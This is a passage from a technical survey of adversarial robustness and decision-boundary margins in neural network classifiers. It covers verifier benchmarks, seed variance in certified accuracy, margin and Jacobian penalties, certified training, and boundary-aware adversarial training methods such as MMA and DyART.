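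One of their constructions exploits a weakness of linear relaxation. The score 0.1 + ReLU(s + 0.1) − ReLU(s) is never below 0.1, because the first ReLU term is always at least as large as the second. A relaxation that bounds the two terms separately loses this relationship. For s between −1 and 1, Fast-Lin gives a lower bound of about −0.4, which is too low to prove that the score is positive. Networks with many such pairs make a verifier split the problem into many cases.

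Troxell and colleagues ran five leading verifiers on 225 robust cases with a limit of 10 minutes each. They also used two existing benchmarks, MNIST_fc (fully connected networks) and oval21 (convolutional networks), with a limit of 6 minutes.

| Verifier | VeriStress-GT (225 cases) | MNIST_fc (90 cases) | oval21 (30 cases) |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 193 | 41 | 15 |
| NeuralSAT | 188 | 35 | 18 |
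| PyRAT | 160 | 47 | 8 |
| Marabou | 122 | 38 | 20 |
| nnenum | 105 | 37 | 3 |

Some failures occurred because a verifier did not support a type of network, such as one with attention layers. No verifier was best on all three benchmarks, and on MNIST_fc even the best one solved only about half the cases.

The benchmark also exposed errors in the verifiers. For some cases, Troxell and colleagues computed the exact ℓ∞ distance with a mixed-integer program and set ε to 99.9% of it. Several verifiers wrongly reported that the prediction could change, mainly because of their numerical tolerances. The mixed-integer solver also has limited precision, so these are the least certain labels in the benchmark. A more dangerous error occurred when ε was larger than the exact distance, where a bug caused one popular verifier to certify networks that were not robust. Its developers have since fixed the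 bug. A certified radius is therefore guaranteed only if the software that computed it is correct.

### Differences between training runs

A certificate applies only to one trained network, and repeating the training can produce a very different result. Le and Cao trained ten small residual networks on MNIST that differed only in the random seed used for training. They stopped each run when test accuracy reached 99.4%, then ran α,β-CROWN on 100 test images with a limit of five minutes per image.

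| ℓ∞ limit ε | Mean share of images certified | Standard deviation across seeds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.006 | 81.6% | 22.3 points |
| 0.007 | 54.3% | 28.9 points |
| 0.008 | 22.3% | 20.5 points |

The standard deviation in ordinary accuracy was only 0.057 points. Le and Cao also surveyed 11 papers on certified robustness and found reported improvements of at most 9.85 points, none with a confidence interval. They concluded that such improvements are unconvincing. That conclusion may be too broad, because their ten networks were trained in the ordinary way, while many of the surveyed methods train networks specifically for certification, and their results may vary less.

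The choice of ε explains part of the variation. The mean share drops by about 59 percentage points between ε = 0.006 and ε = 0.008, so many certified radii must lie in this range. A shift of 0.001 in the distances can change the share at a fixed ε by around 30 points. Timeouts also count as failures, so some of the variation may come from how hard each network is to verify rather than how close the inputs are to its decision boundary.

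In *A Preliminary Study of Critical Robustness Distributions in Neural Network Verification*, Bosman, Hoos and van Rijn (2023) used a verifier to find each input's critical ε, the largest perturbation size at which the network provably still classifies it correctly, instead of fixing ε in advance. For a correct prediction, this is the distance to the decision boundary, up to the precision of the search. For most of the dozen MNIST networks they studied, the distances were consistent with a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithms of the values follow a bell curve. Such a distribution has a long upper tail, so its mean is higher than its median.

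## Margin penalties for neural networks

Attacks and verifiers measure the distance from an input to a trained network's decision boundary. Margin penalties are meant to increase that distance during training by penalizing examples that lie too close to the boundary. SVMs use the exact distance, because a linear classifier has a short formula for it. Computing the exact distance for a neural network at every training step would take far too long, so margin penalties use substitutes that are faster to compute.

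### Why a large score margin is not enough

Multiplying every score of a network by ten multiplies the score margin by ten. The class with the highest score stays the same at every input, so the decision boundary does not move and ρ(x) does not change.

For example, suppose the input x is a single number and the two classes have scores 2x and −2x, so the boundary is at x = 0. At x = 0.5, the score margin is 2 and the boundary distance is 0.5. If the scores are instead 20x and −20x, the score margin is 20 but the distance is still 0.5.

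With two classes, the cross-entropy loss used in ordinary training is log(1 + exp(−m)), where m is the correct class's score minus the other score. The loss falls from 0.13 at m = 2 to 0.000000002 at m = 20, so a network that already classifies every training example correctly can keep lowering its loss by enlarging its scores.

The word "margin" adds to the confusion. *On margin-based generalization prediction in deep neural networks* (2024) points out that researchers use it interchangeably for differences between scores, distances in the input space and distances in a network's hidden layers.

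Even within one network, score margins can rank inputs differently from boundary distances. A network is called margin-consistent if the two rankings agree. This property would be useful, because computing a score margin takes only one run of the network, while estimating a distance takes an attack. The one-dimensional classifier from the earlier sections, f(x) = 1 + ReLU(x) − 5·ReLU(x − 1), is margin-consistent on only part of its input range:

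| Input | Score | Boundary distance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| 0.9 | 1.9 | 0.6 |
| 1.1 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| 1.3 | 0.8 | 0.2 |

Between 1 and 1.5 the score is four times the distance, so the rankings agree. Between 0 and 1 the score rises as the input approaches the boundary, so the rankings are reversed. In general, the rankings agree if the ratio of score margin to distance is about the same at every input. A linear classifier with two classes meets this condition exactly, but one with more classes may not, because the score difference can be steeper for one pair of classes than for another. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues found low curvature in an adversarially trained network. Low curvature makes the ratio easier to predict at a single input, but the slopes also have to be similar across inputs.

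### What ordinary training maximizes

The score margin becomes more informative after correcting for the size of the weights. Lyu and Li (2019), in *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks*, studied networks in which multiplying all weights by c multiplies every score by c^L for some fixed L. ReLU networks without bias terms have this property, and L is their number of layers. Doubling all the weights of a three-layer network therefore multiplies its scores by 8. If θ is the list of all weights, f the score and yᵢ = ±1 the label of example xᵢ, then

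normalized margin = (smallest yᵢf(xᵢ) over the training set) / ‖θ‖₂^L.

Doubling the weights leaves the normalized margin unchanged. Lyu and Li also defined a smoothed version, log(1/total loss)/‖θ‖₂^L, where the total loss is the sum of exp(−yᵢf(xᵢ)) over the N training examples. The smoothed version is below the normalized margin by at most log N/‖θ‖₂^L, which approaches zero as the weights grow.

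They proved that the smoothed margin never decreases once the total loss is below 1, which requires every training example to be classified correctly. They split the movement of θ into a change of length and a change of direction, and showed that the smoothed margin rises whenever the direction changes. The theorem covers ReLU networks only under gradient flow, an idealized gradient descent with infinitely small steps. Its version for ordinary gradient descent requires smooth scores, which excludes ReLU.

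The direction of θ approaches one that satisfies the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions of this problem:

minimize ½‖θ‖₂² subject to yᵢf(xᵢ) ≥ 1 for every training example i.

This is the hard-margin SVM problem with a network's score in place of a linear one. Every optimal solution satisfies the KKT conditions. For a linear score, every point that satisfies the conditions is also optimal, which agrees with the result of Soudry and colleagues that gradient descent finds the SVM boundary. For a network, a point that satisfies them may not even be locally optimal.

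Dividing the normalized margin by the Lipschitz constant of the network with its weights scaled to norm 1 gives a lower bound on the distance from a correctly classified training example to the decision boundary. To test whether this distance increases during training, Lyu and Li trained a convolutional network without bias terms on MNIST for up to 10,000 passes through the training set, raising the step size as the loss fell. In this experiment, they normalized the margin by the product of the layers' weight norms.

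| Epochs | Training loss | Normalized margin | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 38 | 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.000057 | 99.3% |
| 75 | 10⁻¹⁵ | 0.000095 | 99.3% |
| 107 | 10⁻²⁰ | 0.00013 | 99.3% |
| 935 | 10⁻¹²⁰ | 0.00046 | 99.2% |
| 10,000 | 10⁻⁸⁸² | 0.00118 | 99.1% |

Lyu and Li then estimated ℓ2 distances with Carlini and Wagner's attack. Longer training improved robust accuracy on both the training and test sets, although the five networks had almost the same robust accuracy on the test set for ε below 0.2. The last network had 2.6 times the normalized margin of the one before it but was little or no more robust at some values of ε. They suggest that the network's local Lipschitz constant also changed during training, which would explain why the margin and the distance did not grow at the same rate.

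### Margin maximization can favour a fragile network

A network with a larger normalized margin can even have a much smaller boundary distance. *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* (Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir, 2022) illustrates this with two networks that classify the same data. Suppose there are 784 training examples, each with d = 784 dimensions. Example i has the value √784 = 28 in position i and zeros elsewhere. The first half of the examples are labeled positive and the rest negative.

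Both networks have one hidden ReLU unit per example, which adds its output to the score if the example is positive and subtracts it if the example is negative. In network A, unit j has weights 2xⱼ/d and a bias of −1. In network B, unit j has weights xⱼ/d and no bias.

| | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Score at each training example | +1 or −1, all correct | +1 or −1, all correct |
| Sum of squared weights and biases | 1,572 | 785 |
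| ℓ2 distance from each example to the boundary | at least 14 | about 1.4 |

Network B reaches the same scores with smaller weights, so its normalized margin is twice as large as network A's, but its boundary is about ten times closer. In network A, the bias switches off every unit except the one for the current example, and no perturbation smaller than 14 can switch on another. In network B, the other 783 units are exactly at the point of switching on. Starting from a positive example, we can add 1/7 to each of the 392 positions that belong to negative examples. Each of those units then subtracts 0.005 from the score, and together they subtract 2, which lowers it from 1 to −1. This perturbation has an ℓ2 norm of 2.83, and half of it reaches the boundary.

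Vardi and colleagues proved that this is a general tendency of two-layer ReLU networks when the training inputs have norm √d and are nearly orthogonal to each other. They constructed a network like A whose boundary distance at every training example is at least a fixed fraction of √d. They then showed that every network satisfying the KKT conditions is vulnerable to perturbations of size at most a constant times

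√(d/(c²m)),

where m is the number of training examples and c is the share of the smaller class. If m grows in proportion to d, this bound stays constant while √d keeps growing.

The proof uses z, the sum of all training inputs multiplied by their labels, yᵢxᵢ. Under the KKT conditions, the weights of each hidden unit are a combination of training inputs. As a result, subtracting a multiple of z from a positive example does not increase the input of any unit that adds to the score, and it increases the input of every unit that subtracts from the score. The first part of this perturbation brings all the subtracting units to the point of switching on, and the rest lowers the score by at least 2. The same perturbation with its sign reversed works for negative examples.

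The theorem holds for any width and any starting weights, as long as the training loss converges to zero. But it allows at most (d + 1)/3 examples if they are exactly orthogonal, and roughly √d if they are random. The dataset of 784 examples above is too large for the theorem to apply. An extension allows larger datasets if only a few of their examples have the smallest margin.

Experiments suggest that the effect also occurs in cases the proof doesn't cover. Vardi and colleagues trained networks on random inputs with random labels, with input dimension d between 100 and 1,000 and up to d^1.5 examples. A single perturbation, much smaller than √d, changed the prediction for every example whose score was within 10% of the smallest margin. This group included at least 92% of the examples in every setting. Changing the network's width from 100 to 8,000 units made almost no difference.

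These results are consistent with the improvement that Lyu and Li measured, because a network can become more robust during training and still be far less robust than the best network for the same data. It is unclear how much of the theory applies to deeper networks or to photographs, which form clusters of similar images.

### Penalizing the Jacobian

One way to enlarge the boundary distance is to keep the scores from changing quickly near the training examples. The Jacobian J(x) is the matrix of all derivatives of the scores with respect to the input, with one row per class. Its spectral norm, ‖J(x)‖₂, is the largest factor by which the network stretches a tiny perturbation at x. Sokolić, Giryes and colleagues (2016), in *Robust Large Margin Deep Neural Networks*, used it to bound the distance from below. With the constant from the Lipschitz certificate in the previous section, the bound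 is

ρ(x) ≥ score margin / (√2 · S),

where S is the largest spectral norm of the Jacobian within distance ρ(x) of x.

Their own version of the bound multiplies by √2 instead of dividing by it, which makes the bound twice as large. This fails in the example with scores 2x and −2x. At x = 0.5, the score margin is 2 and the spectral norm is √8, so dividing by √2 gives the true distance of 0.5, while multiplying gives 1. The error changes only a constant factor, so it does not affect the argument for penalizing the Jacobian.

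Because S depends on the unknown ρ(x), Sokolić and colleagues also give three weaker bounds that replace S with larger quantities: the largest spectral norm over the convex hull of all inputs, the product of the spectral norms of the layers' weight matrices, and the product of their Frobenius norms. The last bound can be very pessimistic because it uses the Frobenius norm, which is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. For example, a 784 × 784 matrix with orthonormal rows preserves all lengths, so its spectral norm is 1, but its Frobenius norm is 28. With three such layers, the Frobenius bound is about 22,000 times smaller than the bound based on the product of spectral norms.

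The training penalty is the average of ‖J(xᵢ)‖²_F over the training examples, added to the usual loss. Sokolić and colleagues use the Frobenius norm because the gradient of the spectral norm requires a computationally demanding matrix decomposition. The penalty still takes a lot of computation, since it needs a separate gradient for every class. A faster version considers one layer at a time and one randomly chosen class per example, which adds only one gradient per example.

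The penalty acts only at the training examples, whereas the bound depends on the largest Jacobian in a ball around each one. The Jacobian can behave differently away from the training examples, as one of their experiments shows. They trained networks with 2 to 5 layers on 5,000 MNIST images, using normalized weights and no Jacobian penalty. As depth increased, the Jacobian's largest spectral norm fell on the training images but rose on the test images.

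### Penalizing the gradient of the loss

Double backpropagation, which Drucker and Le Cun introduced in 1992, penalizes a single gradient instead of one per class. For each training example x with label y, it minimizes

L(f(x), y) + λ · ‖∇L(f(x), y)‖₂²,

where the gradient is taken with respect to the input. Training first computes this gradient by backpropagation and then backpropagates through that computation to update the weights. Etmann and colleagues used this method to produce the networks of varying robustness for their study of saliency maps. On MNIST, they increased λ from 10 to 180,000 and stopped before the networks began to degenerate. On ImageNet, they used values from 10,000 to 10 million and trained for 35 epochs on two graphics processors.

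The loss gradient becomes small when the network is confident, even if the boundary is close. In the example with scores 2x and −2x, the squared gradient at x = 0.5 is 0.23. Multiplying the scores by ten reduces it to less than 10⁻¹⁴, although the distance is still 0.5. Scaling has the opposite effect on a misclassified example. At x = −0.5 with the same label, it raises the squared gradient from 12 to 1,600. Mistakes on the training set therefore discourage larger scores, but a network without mistakes can shrink the penalty by enlarging its scores. This may be one reason why such large values of λ were useful.

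The Jacobian penalty has the same weakness when the network's outputs are probabilities, as in the networks of Sokolić and colleagues. A very confident network outputs probabilities close to 0 and 1, which hardly change near the training examples.

### A hinge loss on the linearised distance

Dividing the score difference by its slope removes the effect of scaling. Elsayed, Krishnan and colleagues (2018), in *Large Margin Deep Networks for Classification*, put this quotient, the linearised distance, into a hinge loss. For an example with label y, each other class i contributes

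max(0, γ + (fᵢ(x) − f_y(x)) / ‖∇fᵢ(x) − ∇f_y(x)‖*),

where γ is the desired distance. The loss takes either the sum or the maximum over the other classes. If the prediction is correct and the linearised distance to class i is at least γ, the contribution is zero. If the distance is smaller, the contribution is the shortfall. If class i has the higher score, the contribution is γ plus the distance back to the boundary.

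With scores 2x and −2x, γ = 1 and x = 0.5, the loss is 1 − 2/4 = 0.5. Multiplying the scores by ten gives 1 − 20/40, which is also 0.5. Scaling up the scores therefore doesn't reduce the loss.

Elsayed and colleagues also apply the loss to hidden layers, replacing x with the layer's output and taking gradients with respect to that output. Scaling again causes a problem. If we multiply the weights and biases of one ReLU layer by ten and divide the weights of the next layer by ten, the network's predictions stay the same, but the distances in the first of the two layers become ten times larger. *Predicting the Generalization Gap in Deep Networks with Margin Distributions* (2018) also notes that rescaling can change distances in hidden layers without affecting classification.

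Because the loss contains gradients, updating the weights would require second derivatives. Elsayed and colleagues avoid these by treating the denominator as a constant during each update and recomputing it afterwards. Training then takes 20% to 60% longer than with cross-entropy. On MNIST, they found almost the same accuracy whether or not the denominator was held constant. But holding it constant means that updates directly increase only the score difference and do not directly reduce the slope. The method becomes a hinge loss on the score margin that gives more weight to examples with gentle slopes. Similar accuracy does not show that both versions produce similar boundary distances.

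On clean MNIST images, the margin loss and cross-entropy both reached 99.4% accuracy, and a hinge loss on the scores reached 99.2%. When Elsayed and colleagues replaced 80% of the training labels with random wrong ones, the network with an ℓ2 margin loss at all layers reached 96.4% and the cross-entropy network reached 93.9%. The ℓ∞ version did slightly worse than cross-entropy at this and other noise levels. Applying the loss only to the input consistently did worse than applying it to all layers, so the input distance alone does not explain the benefit.

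"Large Margin Deep Networks for Classification" (2018) reports improvements in robustness to adversarial perturbations of up to 21% on MNIST, 14% on CIFAR-10 and 11% on ImageNet over common baselines. These figures depend on the attacks of the time. The paper's margin loss may also cause gradient masking, so the improvement might be smaller under a stronger attack.

### Training for a certified margin

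A penalty based on a proven lower bound cannot overstate the distance in this way. Lipschitz-margin training uses the certificate from the previous section, ρ(x) ≥ score margin/(√2·L), where L is now the Lipschitz constant of the network's scores. To train for a certified radius of ε, it adds √2·L·ε to the score of every wrong class before computing the loss. The correct class then has the highest adjusted score only if the certified radius is greater than ε.

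In the example with scores 2x and −2x, √2·L is 4. At x = 0.5 with ε = 1, the wrong class's score rises by 4, so the adjusted difference is 2 − 4 = −2 and the cross-entropy loss is 2.1. Multiplying all scores by ten changes the adjusted difference to −20 and raises the loss to 20. Larger scores therefore increase the loss when the certified radius is below the required ε, and reduce it only when the radius already exceeds ε.

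Training requires a value of L at every step. The product of the layers' spectral norms takes little compute, but it is usually too large, so training flattens the scores more than necessary. Alternatively, every layer can be built with a Lipschitz constant of at most 1. The whole network then has L ≤ 1, so its scores cannot grow without limit on a bounded set of inputs, and the score margin divided by √2 is a certified radius. Lyu and Li suggested combining such constraints with longer training, so that growth in the normalized margin would more reliably increase the distance to the boundary.

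For ℓ∞ perturbations, another family of methods bounds the scores separately around each example. Interval bound propagation computes lower and upper bounds on every unit, layer by layer, for all perturbations of size at most ε. It then applies the cross-entropy loss to the lower bounds on the score differences, which gives an upper bound on the worst-case loss. For the one-dimensional ReLU classifier at x = 0.5 with ε = 0.6, the first unit's output is between 0 and 1.1 and the second's is between 0 and 0.1. The lower bound on the score is therefore 1 + 0 − 5 × 0.1 = 0.5, and the loss is 0.47. The true minimum score in this range is 1, which gives a loss of 0.31.

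Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026) report in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* that training methods with tighter linear relaxations consistently do worse than those with intervals. They cite earlier work that attributes this to a less continuous loss that is harder to optimize. However, training on the interval loss alone constrains the network so much that ordinary accuracy falls, so the leading methods combine it with a loss on perturbed inputs found by an attack.

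The method of Melis and colleagues, AD-CERT, uses a second network as a teacher. The teacher has the same architecture and has already undergone adversarial training. The loss is

(1 − α) · D + α · (interval loss),

where D measures how far the new network's probabilities on a perturbed image are from the teacher's probabilities on the original, and α is between 0 and 1. Compared with ordinary adversarial training, the teacher's probabilities replace the label. The computing cost is that of interval training plus an attack, with one extra run of the teacher. Melis and colleagues report the best certified accuracy on several ℓ∞ benchmarks for ReLU networks. They also report up to 5.40 percentage points more certified accuracy than with a method that makes the new network imitate the teacher's internal features.

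### Do larger margins improve generalization?

Many researchers have hoped that larger margins would also improve accuracy on new data. The survey *Recent Advances in Large Margin Learning* (2021) concludes that large margins improve both generalization and robustness in deep networks. To see why margins could help generalization in theory, suppose that a network classifies every training example correctly and that each example is more than γ from the decision boundary. If we cover the input space with balls of radius γ/2, any two points in the same ball are at most γ apart. The network therefore gives a new input the same class as any training example in its ball, and this prediction is correct if the two have the same true class. When γ is larger, fewer balls are needed, so a new input is more likely to share one with a training example.

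Sokolić and colleagues turned this argument into a bound. If the inputs lie on a k-dimensional surface that (C/r)^k balls of radius r can cover, the gap between training error and expected test error is, up to a small term for bad luck in sampling, at most

√(log 2 · K · 2^(k+1) · C^k / (γ^k · m)),

where K is the number of classes and m is the number of training examples. For k = 10, doubling γ makes this bound 32 times smaller. However, the bound is often too large to be informative. With ten classes, k = 10 and C = 10γ, it falls below 100% only if there are more than 10¹⁴ training examples. MNIST has 60,000.

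The experiments provide more practical support. The table compares test accuracy with and without the full Jacobian penalty. LaRED contains depth images of 81 hand gestures, and its test images show people absent from the training set. The comparison networks used weight decay (a penalty on the squared weights) for MNIST and LaRED, and batch normalization, which rescales the outputs of each layer, for CIFAR-10.

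| Data | Training images | Comparison network | With Jacobian penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,000 | 94.0% | 96.0% |
| MNIST | 50,000 | 99.1% | 99.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2,500 | 60.9% | 66.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 87.4% | 89.0% |
| LaRED, new people | 2,000 | 31.5% | 32.6% |
| LaRED, new people | 50,000 | 45.1% | 46.8% |

The penalty improved accuracy in every case on MNIST and CIFAR-10, and the improvement was largest with few training images. These results do not include boundary distances, so they cannot show that larger distances caused the improvement.

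Lyu and Li did estimate distances in their long training runs, and their results suggest the opposite. The normalized margin and robustness both increased, but test accuracy fell slightly. Accuracy on MNIST has little room to improve, so this is weak evidence that larger margins reduce accuracy, but it does show that they don't always increase it. Stronger robust training reduces accuracy more clearly. Etmann and colleagues wrote in 2019 that every known defence reduced accuracy, and the CIFAR-10 networks of Zhang and colleagues lost almost ten percentage points of accuracy as their robustness increased.

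Both findings can be true if the effect depends on how much distance a method requires. A mild penalty makes a network less likely to fit accidental details of a small training set, but requiring large distances can force it to ignore small features that help identify the class.

Other researchers use margins to predict how well a network generalizes, without trying to change the margins. *Predicting the Generalization Gap in Deep Networks with Margin Distributions* bases its predictions on the signed linearised distances of the training examples, measured at several layers. It uses the distribution of these distances instead of only the smallest one, which the SVM relies on.

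Theory offers less guidance for deep networks than for linear ones. Wei and Ma (2019) noted in *Improved Sample Complexities for Deep Networks and Robust Classification* that bounds based on the score margin become complicated in deep networks and sometimes grow exponentially with depth. They proposed an "all-layer margin" that relates more directly to generalization, and a training algorithm that increases it and improved both ordinary and robust test accuracy over strong baselines. As of 2024, *On margin-based generalization prediction in deep neural networks* still said that the theoretical foundation for deep networks had not been established.

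## Training on the nearest boundary points

Margin penalties use substitutes for the boundary distance. Another approach is to run a short attack on each input to find a point close to the nearest boundary point, then adjust the weights using the gradient at that point. The gradient at the nearest boundary point itself gives the rate at which the distance changes with each weight.

### How the distance responds to the weights

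Let f(x, θ) be the score of a two-class network, where θ is the list of all its weights and biases. Suppose that f is positive at x and that p is the nearest boundary point in the ℓ2 norm. Let g be the gradient of f with respect to the input at p. If the boundary is smooth there, g points from p straight back to x, so

p − x = −ρ(x) · g/‖g‖₂.

As training changes θ, the nearest boundary point p moves too. The score at p remains zero throughout, so its rate of change is zero:

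g·p′ + (∂f/∂θ)·θ′ = 0.

Here p′ and θ′ are the rates of change of p and θ, and ∂f/∂θ is the derivative of the score at p. The distance ρ = ‖p − x‖₂ grows at the rate at which p moves directly away from x. Sideways movement of p does not affect this rate. Therefore

ρ′ = −g·p′/‖g‖₂ = (∂f/∂θ)·θ′/‖g‖₂.

This holds for every direction in which θ can change, so

∂ρ/∂θ = (∂f/∂θ at p) / ‖g‖₂.

Raising the score at p moves the boundary away from x, and it moves farther where the score has a gentle slope.

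For a linear classifier, f = w·x + b and g = w, so the formula gives ∂ρ/∂b = 1/‖w‖₂ and ∂ρ/∂w = p/‖w‖₂. Differentiating the exact distance (w·x + b)/‖w‖₂ with respect to w gives

x/‖w‖₂ − (w·x + b)w/‖w‖₂³,

which is the same result, because p = x − ρw/‖w‖₂.

With w = (3, 4), b = −5 and x = (3, 4), the distance from x to the boundary is 4 and the nearest boundary point p is (0.6, 0.8). Increasing the first weight from 3 to 3.1 should add about 0.1 × 0.6/5 = 0.012 to the distance, and the exact new distance is 4.011. Using the derivative of the score at x instead of p would predict an increase of 0.06, because it ignores the growth of ‖w‖₂.

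Multiplying w and b by the same number leaves the score at p at zero, so the formula correctly predicts no change in distance.

In *Exploring and Exploiting Decision Boundary Dynamics for Adversarial Robustness*, Xu, Sun and colleagues (2023) proved the formula for every ℓp norm from ℓ1 to ℓ∞, with the dual norm of g in the denominator. With more than two classes, f is the correct class's score minus the highest other score. The formula requires the nearest boundary point p to move smoothly, but p can jump when a different part of the boundary becomes the nearest. If an attack finds a point that is only locally nearest, the formula describes the distance to that part of the boundary.

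### Max-Margin Adversarial training

Ding, Sharma and colleagues (2018), in *MMA Training*, derived a similar formula for smooth norms and built a training method on it. Max-Margin Adversarial (MMA) training aims to minimize

Σ max(0, d_max − ρ(xᵢ)) + β · Σ L(f(xⱼ), yⱼ).

The left-hand sum covers the correctly classified training inputs and the right-hand sum the misclassified ones. L is the ordinary loss, β sets the balance between the two sums, and d_max is the distance beyond which an input no longer contributes. If every training input is classified correctly and lies closer than d_max to the boundary, training maximizes the average distance, whereas an SVM maximizes the smallest distance.

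In practice, the algorithm works as follows:

1. Sort a batch of training inputs into correct and wrong predictions.
2. For each correct input, run PGD with a radius equal to the distance found for that input in the previous pass through the data.
3. Search along the direction of the resulting perturbation for the point where the class changes. Use this point as an estimate of the nearest boundary point.
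4. If the point is closer than d_max, lower the cross-entropy loss there, using the correct label. This raises the correct class's score relative to the others and moves the boundary outward.
5. For each wrong prediction, lower the ordinary loss at the input itself.

The training objective also includes the ordinary loss on correctly classified inputs, with a weight of 1/3, compared with 2/3 for the boundary points. Without it, the loss was so flat around the inputs that it was hard to find nearby boundary points with PGD.

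MMA training needs labels, although the boundary distance ρ(x) can be computed without them. The label determines whether an input is classified correctly, and so whether the boundary should move away from it or towards it. Increasing ρ(x) for a misclassified input would make the mistake harder to correct. The label also determines which class's score to raise at the boundary point.

Xu, Sun and colleagues objected that MMA training does not properly follow the gradient of the distance, because it treats the factor 1/‖g‖ as a constant. Suppose the slope ‖g‖ at the boundary is 1 for one input and 10 for another. Raising the score by 0.1 at both boundary points moves the boundary by about 0.1 for the first input and 0.01 for the second. An update that follows the exact gradient would therefore give the first input ten times the weight, while MMA training weights both equally.

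### Comparison with a fixed ε

The standard form of adversarial training, which Madry and colleagues introduced in 2017, uses the same ε for every input. It minimizes the average of

max L(f(x + e), y) over all e with ‖e‖ ≤ ε,

and uses PGD to approximate the maximum. Ding and colleagues showed that the effect on an input depends on how ε compares with its boundary distance. If ε equals ρ(x), an update that reduces the worst score difference in the ball cannot reduce the distance. If ε is smaller, the update raises a lower bound on the distance. If ε is larger, it raises only an upper bound, and the distance itself may shrink.

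For example, suppose inputs are single numbers and the score is 1 − 2x, so the input 0 is at distance 0.5 from the boundary. With ε = 1, the worst perturbed input is 1, where the score is −1. An update that changes the score to 0.4 − 0.9x raises the score at 1 to −0.5, so the worst-case loss falls. But the boundary moves from 0.5 to about 0.44, closer to the input. MMA training instead uses the loss at the old boundary point, 0.5, which rises because the score there falls from 0 to −0.05.

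To see whether this happens in practice, Ding and colleagues tracked 500 CIFAR-10 training images, estimating their ℓ2 distances with the DDN attack. After adversarial training with ε = 2.5, 37.8% of the images had distances below 0.05, compared with 20.4% after MMA training with d_max = 3. They assign misclassified images a distance of zero, so part of this difference may reflect how many training images each model misclassified.

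An experiment with a large ℓ∞ perturbation limit, ε, also supports the analysis. With ε set to 24/255 from the start, adversarial training reached only 10.9% ordinary accuracy, close to random guessing. Increasing ε gradually from zero over 50 epochs raised this to 58.4%.

The following table gives accuracies on CIFAR-10 test images for ℓ∞ perturbations. The perturbations were computed with PGD on the network itself or transferred from other networks. The last column averages robust accuracy over eight limits on perturbation size, from 4/255 to 32/255.

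| Training | Ordinary accuracy | ε = 4/255 | ε = 8/255 | ε = 16/255 | Mean robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed ε, 8/255 | 85.1% | 67.7% | 46.5% | 12.3% | 20.0% |
| Fixed ε, 16/255 | 68.9% | 58.0% | 46.1% | 22.7% | 23.2% |
| MMA, d_max = 12/255 | 88.6% | 68.0% | 43.4% | 11.5% | 19.2% |
| MMA, d_max = 32/255 | 84.4% | 64.8% | 47.2% | 18.9% | 22.5% |
| TRADES | 84.9% | 71.0% | 52.9% | 18.2% | 23.7% |

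MMA training with the larger d_max came close to the mean robust accuracy of fixed-ε training at 16/255, and its ordinary accuracy was about 15 points higher. It was also less sensitive to its main setting. However, TRADES did better than MMA training at every perturbation limit up to 12/255 and slightly better on average.

PGD alone overstated the robustness of some MMA networks. One network trained without the additional ordinary loss had a robust accuracy of 53.7% at 8/255 under direct PGD, which fell to 46.3% when Ding and colleagues added transferred perturbations. With the additional loss, the gap was about 3 points. The researchers doubted that gradient masking was the cause, because a gradient-free attack tested on 100 images did not succeed on any image where PGD had failed.

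### Weighting inputs by their distance

Other methods keep a fixed ε but give more weight to inputs near the boundary. *Geometry-aware Instance-reweighted Adversarial Training* (2020) introduced GAIRAT, which estimates closeness by the number of PGD steps needed to change the prediction. The loss on the perturbed input gets a larger weight when fewer steps are needed. According to *Local Reweighting for Adversarial Training* (2021), the weights average 1 over the training set, and every input has the same weight during an initial period of training.

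A step count is a crude measure of distance. If each PGD step changes a pixel by at most 0.007, boundaries at ℓ∞ distances of 0.008 and 0.013 both take at least two steps to reach. The count also depends on PGD's path, since an indirect path takes more steps.

*Probabilistic Margins for Instance Reweighting in Adversarial Training* (2021) proposed MAIL, which avoids these problems by using a margin between the network's class probabilities. This margin is continuous and does not depend on PGD's path. However, it is measured in the network's output, so it can rank inputs differently from their distances to the boundary.

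Both methods looked weaker when Xu, Sun and colleagues tested them with AutoAttack, the ensemble that RobustBench uses. At 8/255 on CIFAR-10, GAIRAT had a robust accuracy of 38.2%, compared with 53.2% for ordinary adversarial training. MAIL combined with TRADES reached 50.1%, compared with 54.3% for TRADES alone. In a second set of experiments with a different normalization method, GAIRAT again did much worse than ordinary adversarial training (37.8% against 46.3%). MAIL with TRADES reached 48.6%, which was better than ordinary adversarial training but slightly worse than TRADES alone.

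The GAIRAT paper concedes that the method defends very well against PGD but less well against some other attacks, and argues that training against one attack cannot be expected to protect against all of them. This does not explain GAIRAT's large drop under AutoAttack, because the ordinary adversarial training in the comparison also used only PGD and dropped far less. The MAIL paper claims better results than the leading methods of its time. These tests do not support that claim, although they were run by the developers of a competing method.

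### The speed of the boundary

That competing method, Dynamics-Aware Robust Training (DyART), is based on an analysis of how training moves the boundary. Xu, Sun and colleagues define the boundary's speed at an input as ρ′, the rate at which the input's distance to the boundary changes. A positive speed means the input is becoming more robust. The formula above gives the speed for any training method, given θ′, the method's change to the weights.

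The researchers measured the speed for one step of adversarial training at an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255, starting from two partly trained CIFAR-10 networks. One had been trained normally and had a robust accuracy of 0%, while the other had been trained adversarially and had a robust accuracy of 42%. They used FAB to search for the nearest boundary points and kept only those that approximately met the conditions for a nearest point.

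Among the correctly classified images within 8/255 of the boundary, the speed was negative for 28.8% on the first network and 29.4% on the second. The boundary was moving towards these images even though they were among those used to compute the step.

Some of this conflict is unavoidable. For example, a threshold between a positive example at 1 and a negative example at −1 cannot move away from either example without approaching the other. A negative speed is more worrying when the boundary approaches an input that is already very close while moving away from an input that is farther off.

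DyART adds a penalty on each correctly classified input with a distance below r₀:

h(ρ) = (1/α) · exp(−αρ).

The slope of this function has size exp(−αρ), so training gives the most weight to the smallest distances. Inputs at distance r₀ or more receive no penalty. Unlike MMA training, DyART includes the factor 1/‖g‖ in its updates.

FAB would be too slow for training because it needs a gradient for every class at each step. DyART therefore replaces the highest wrong score with a smooth approximation,

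(1/β) · log Σ exp(β · score of each wrong class).

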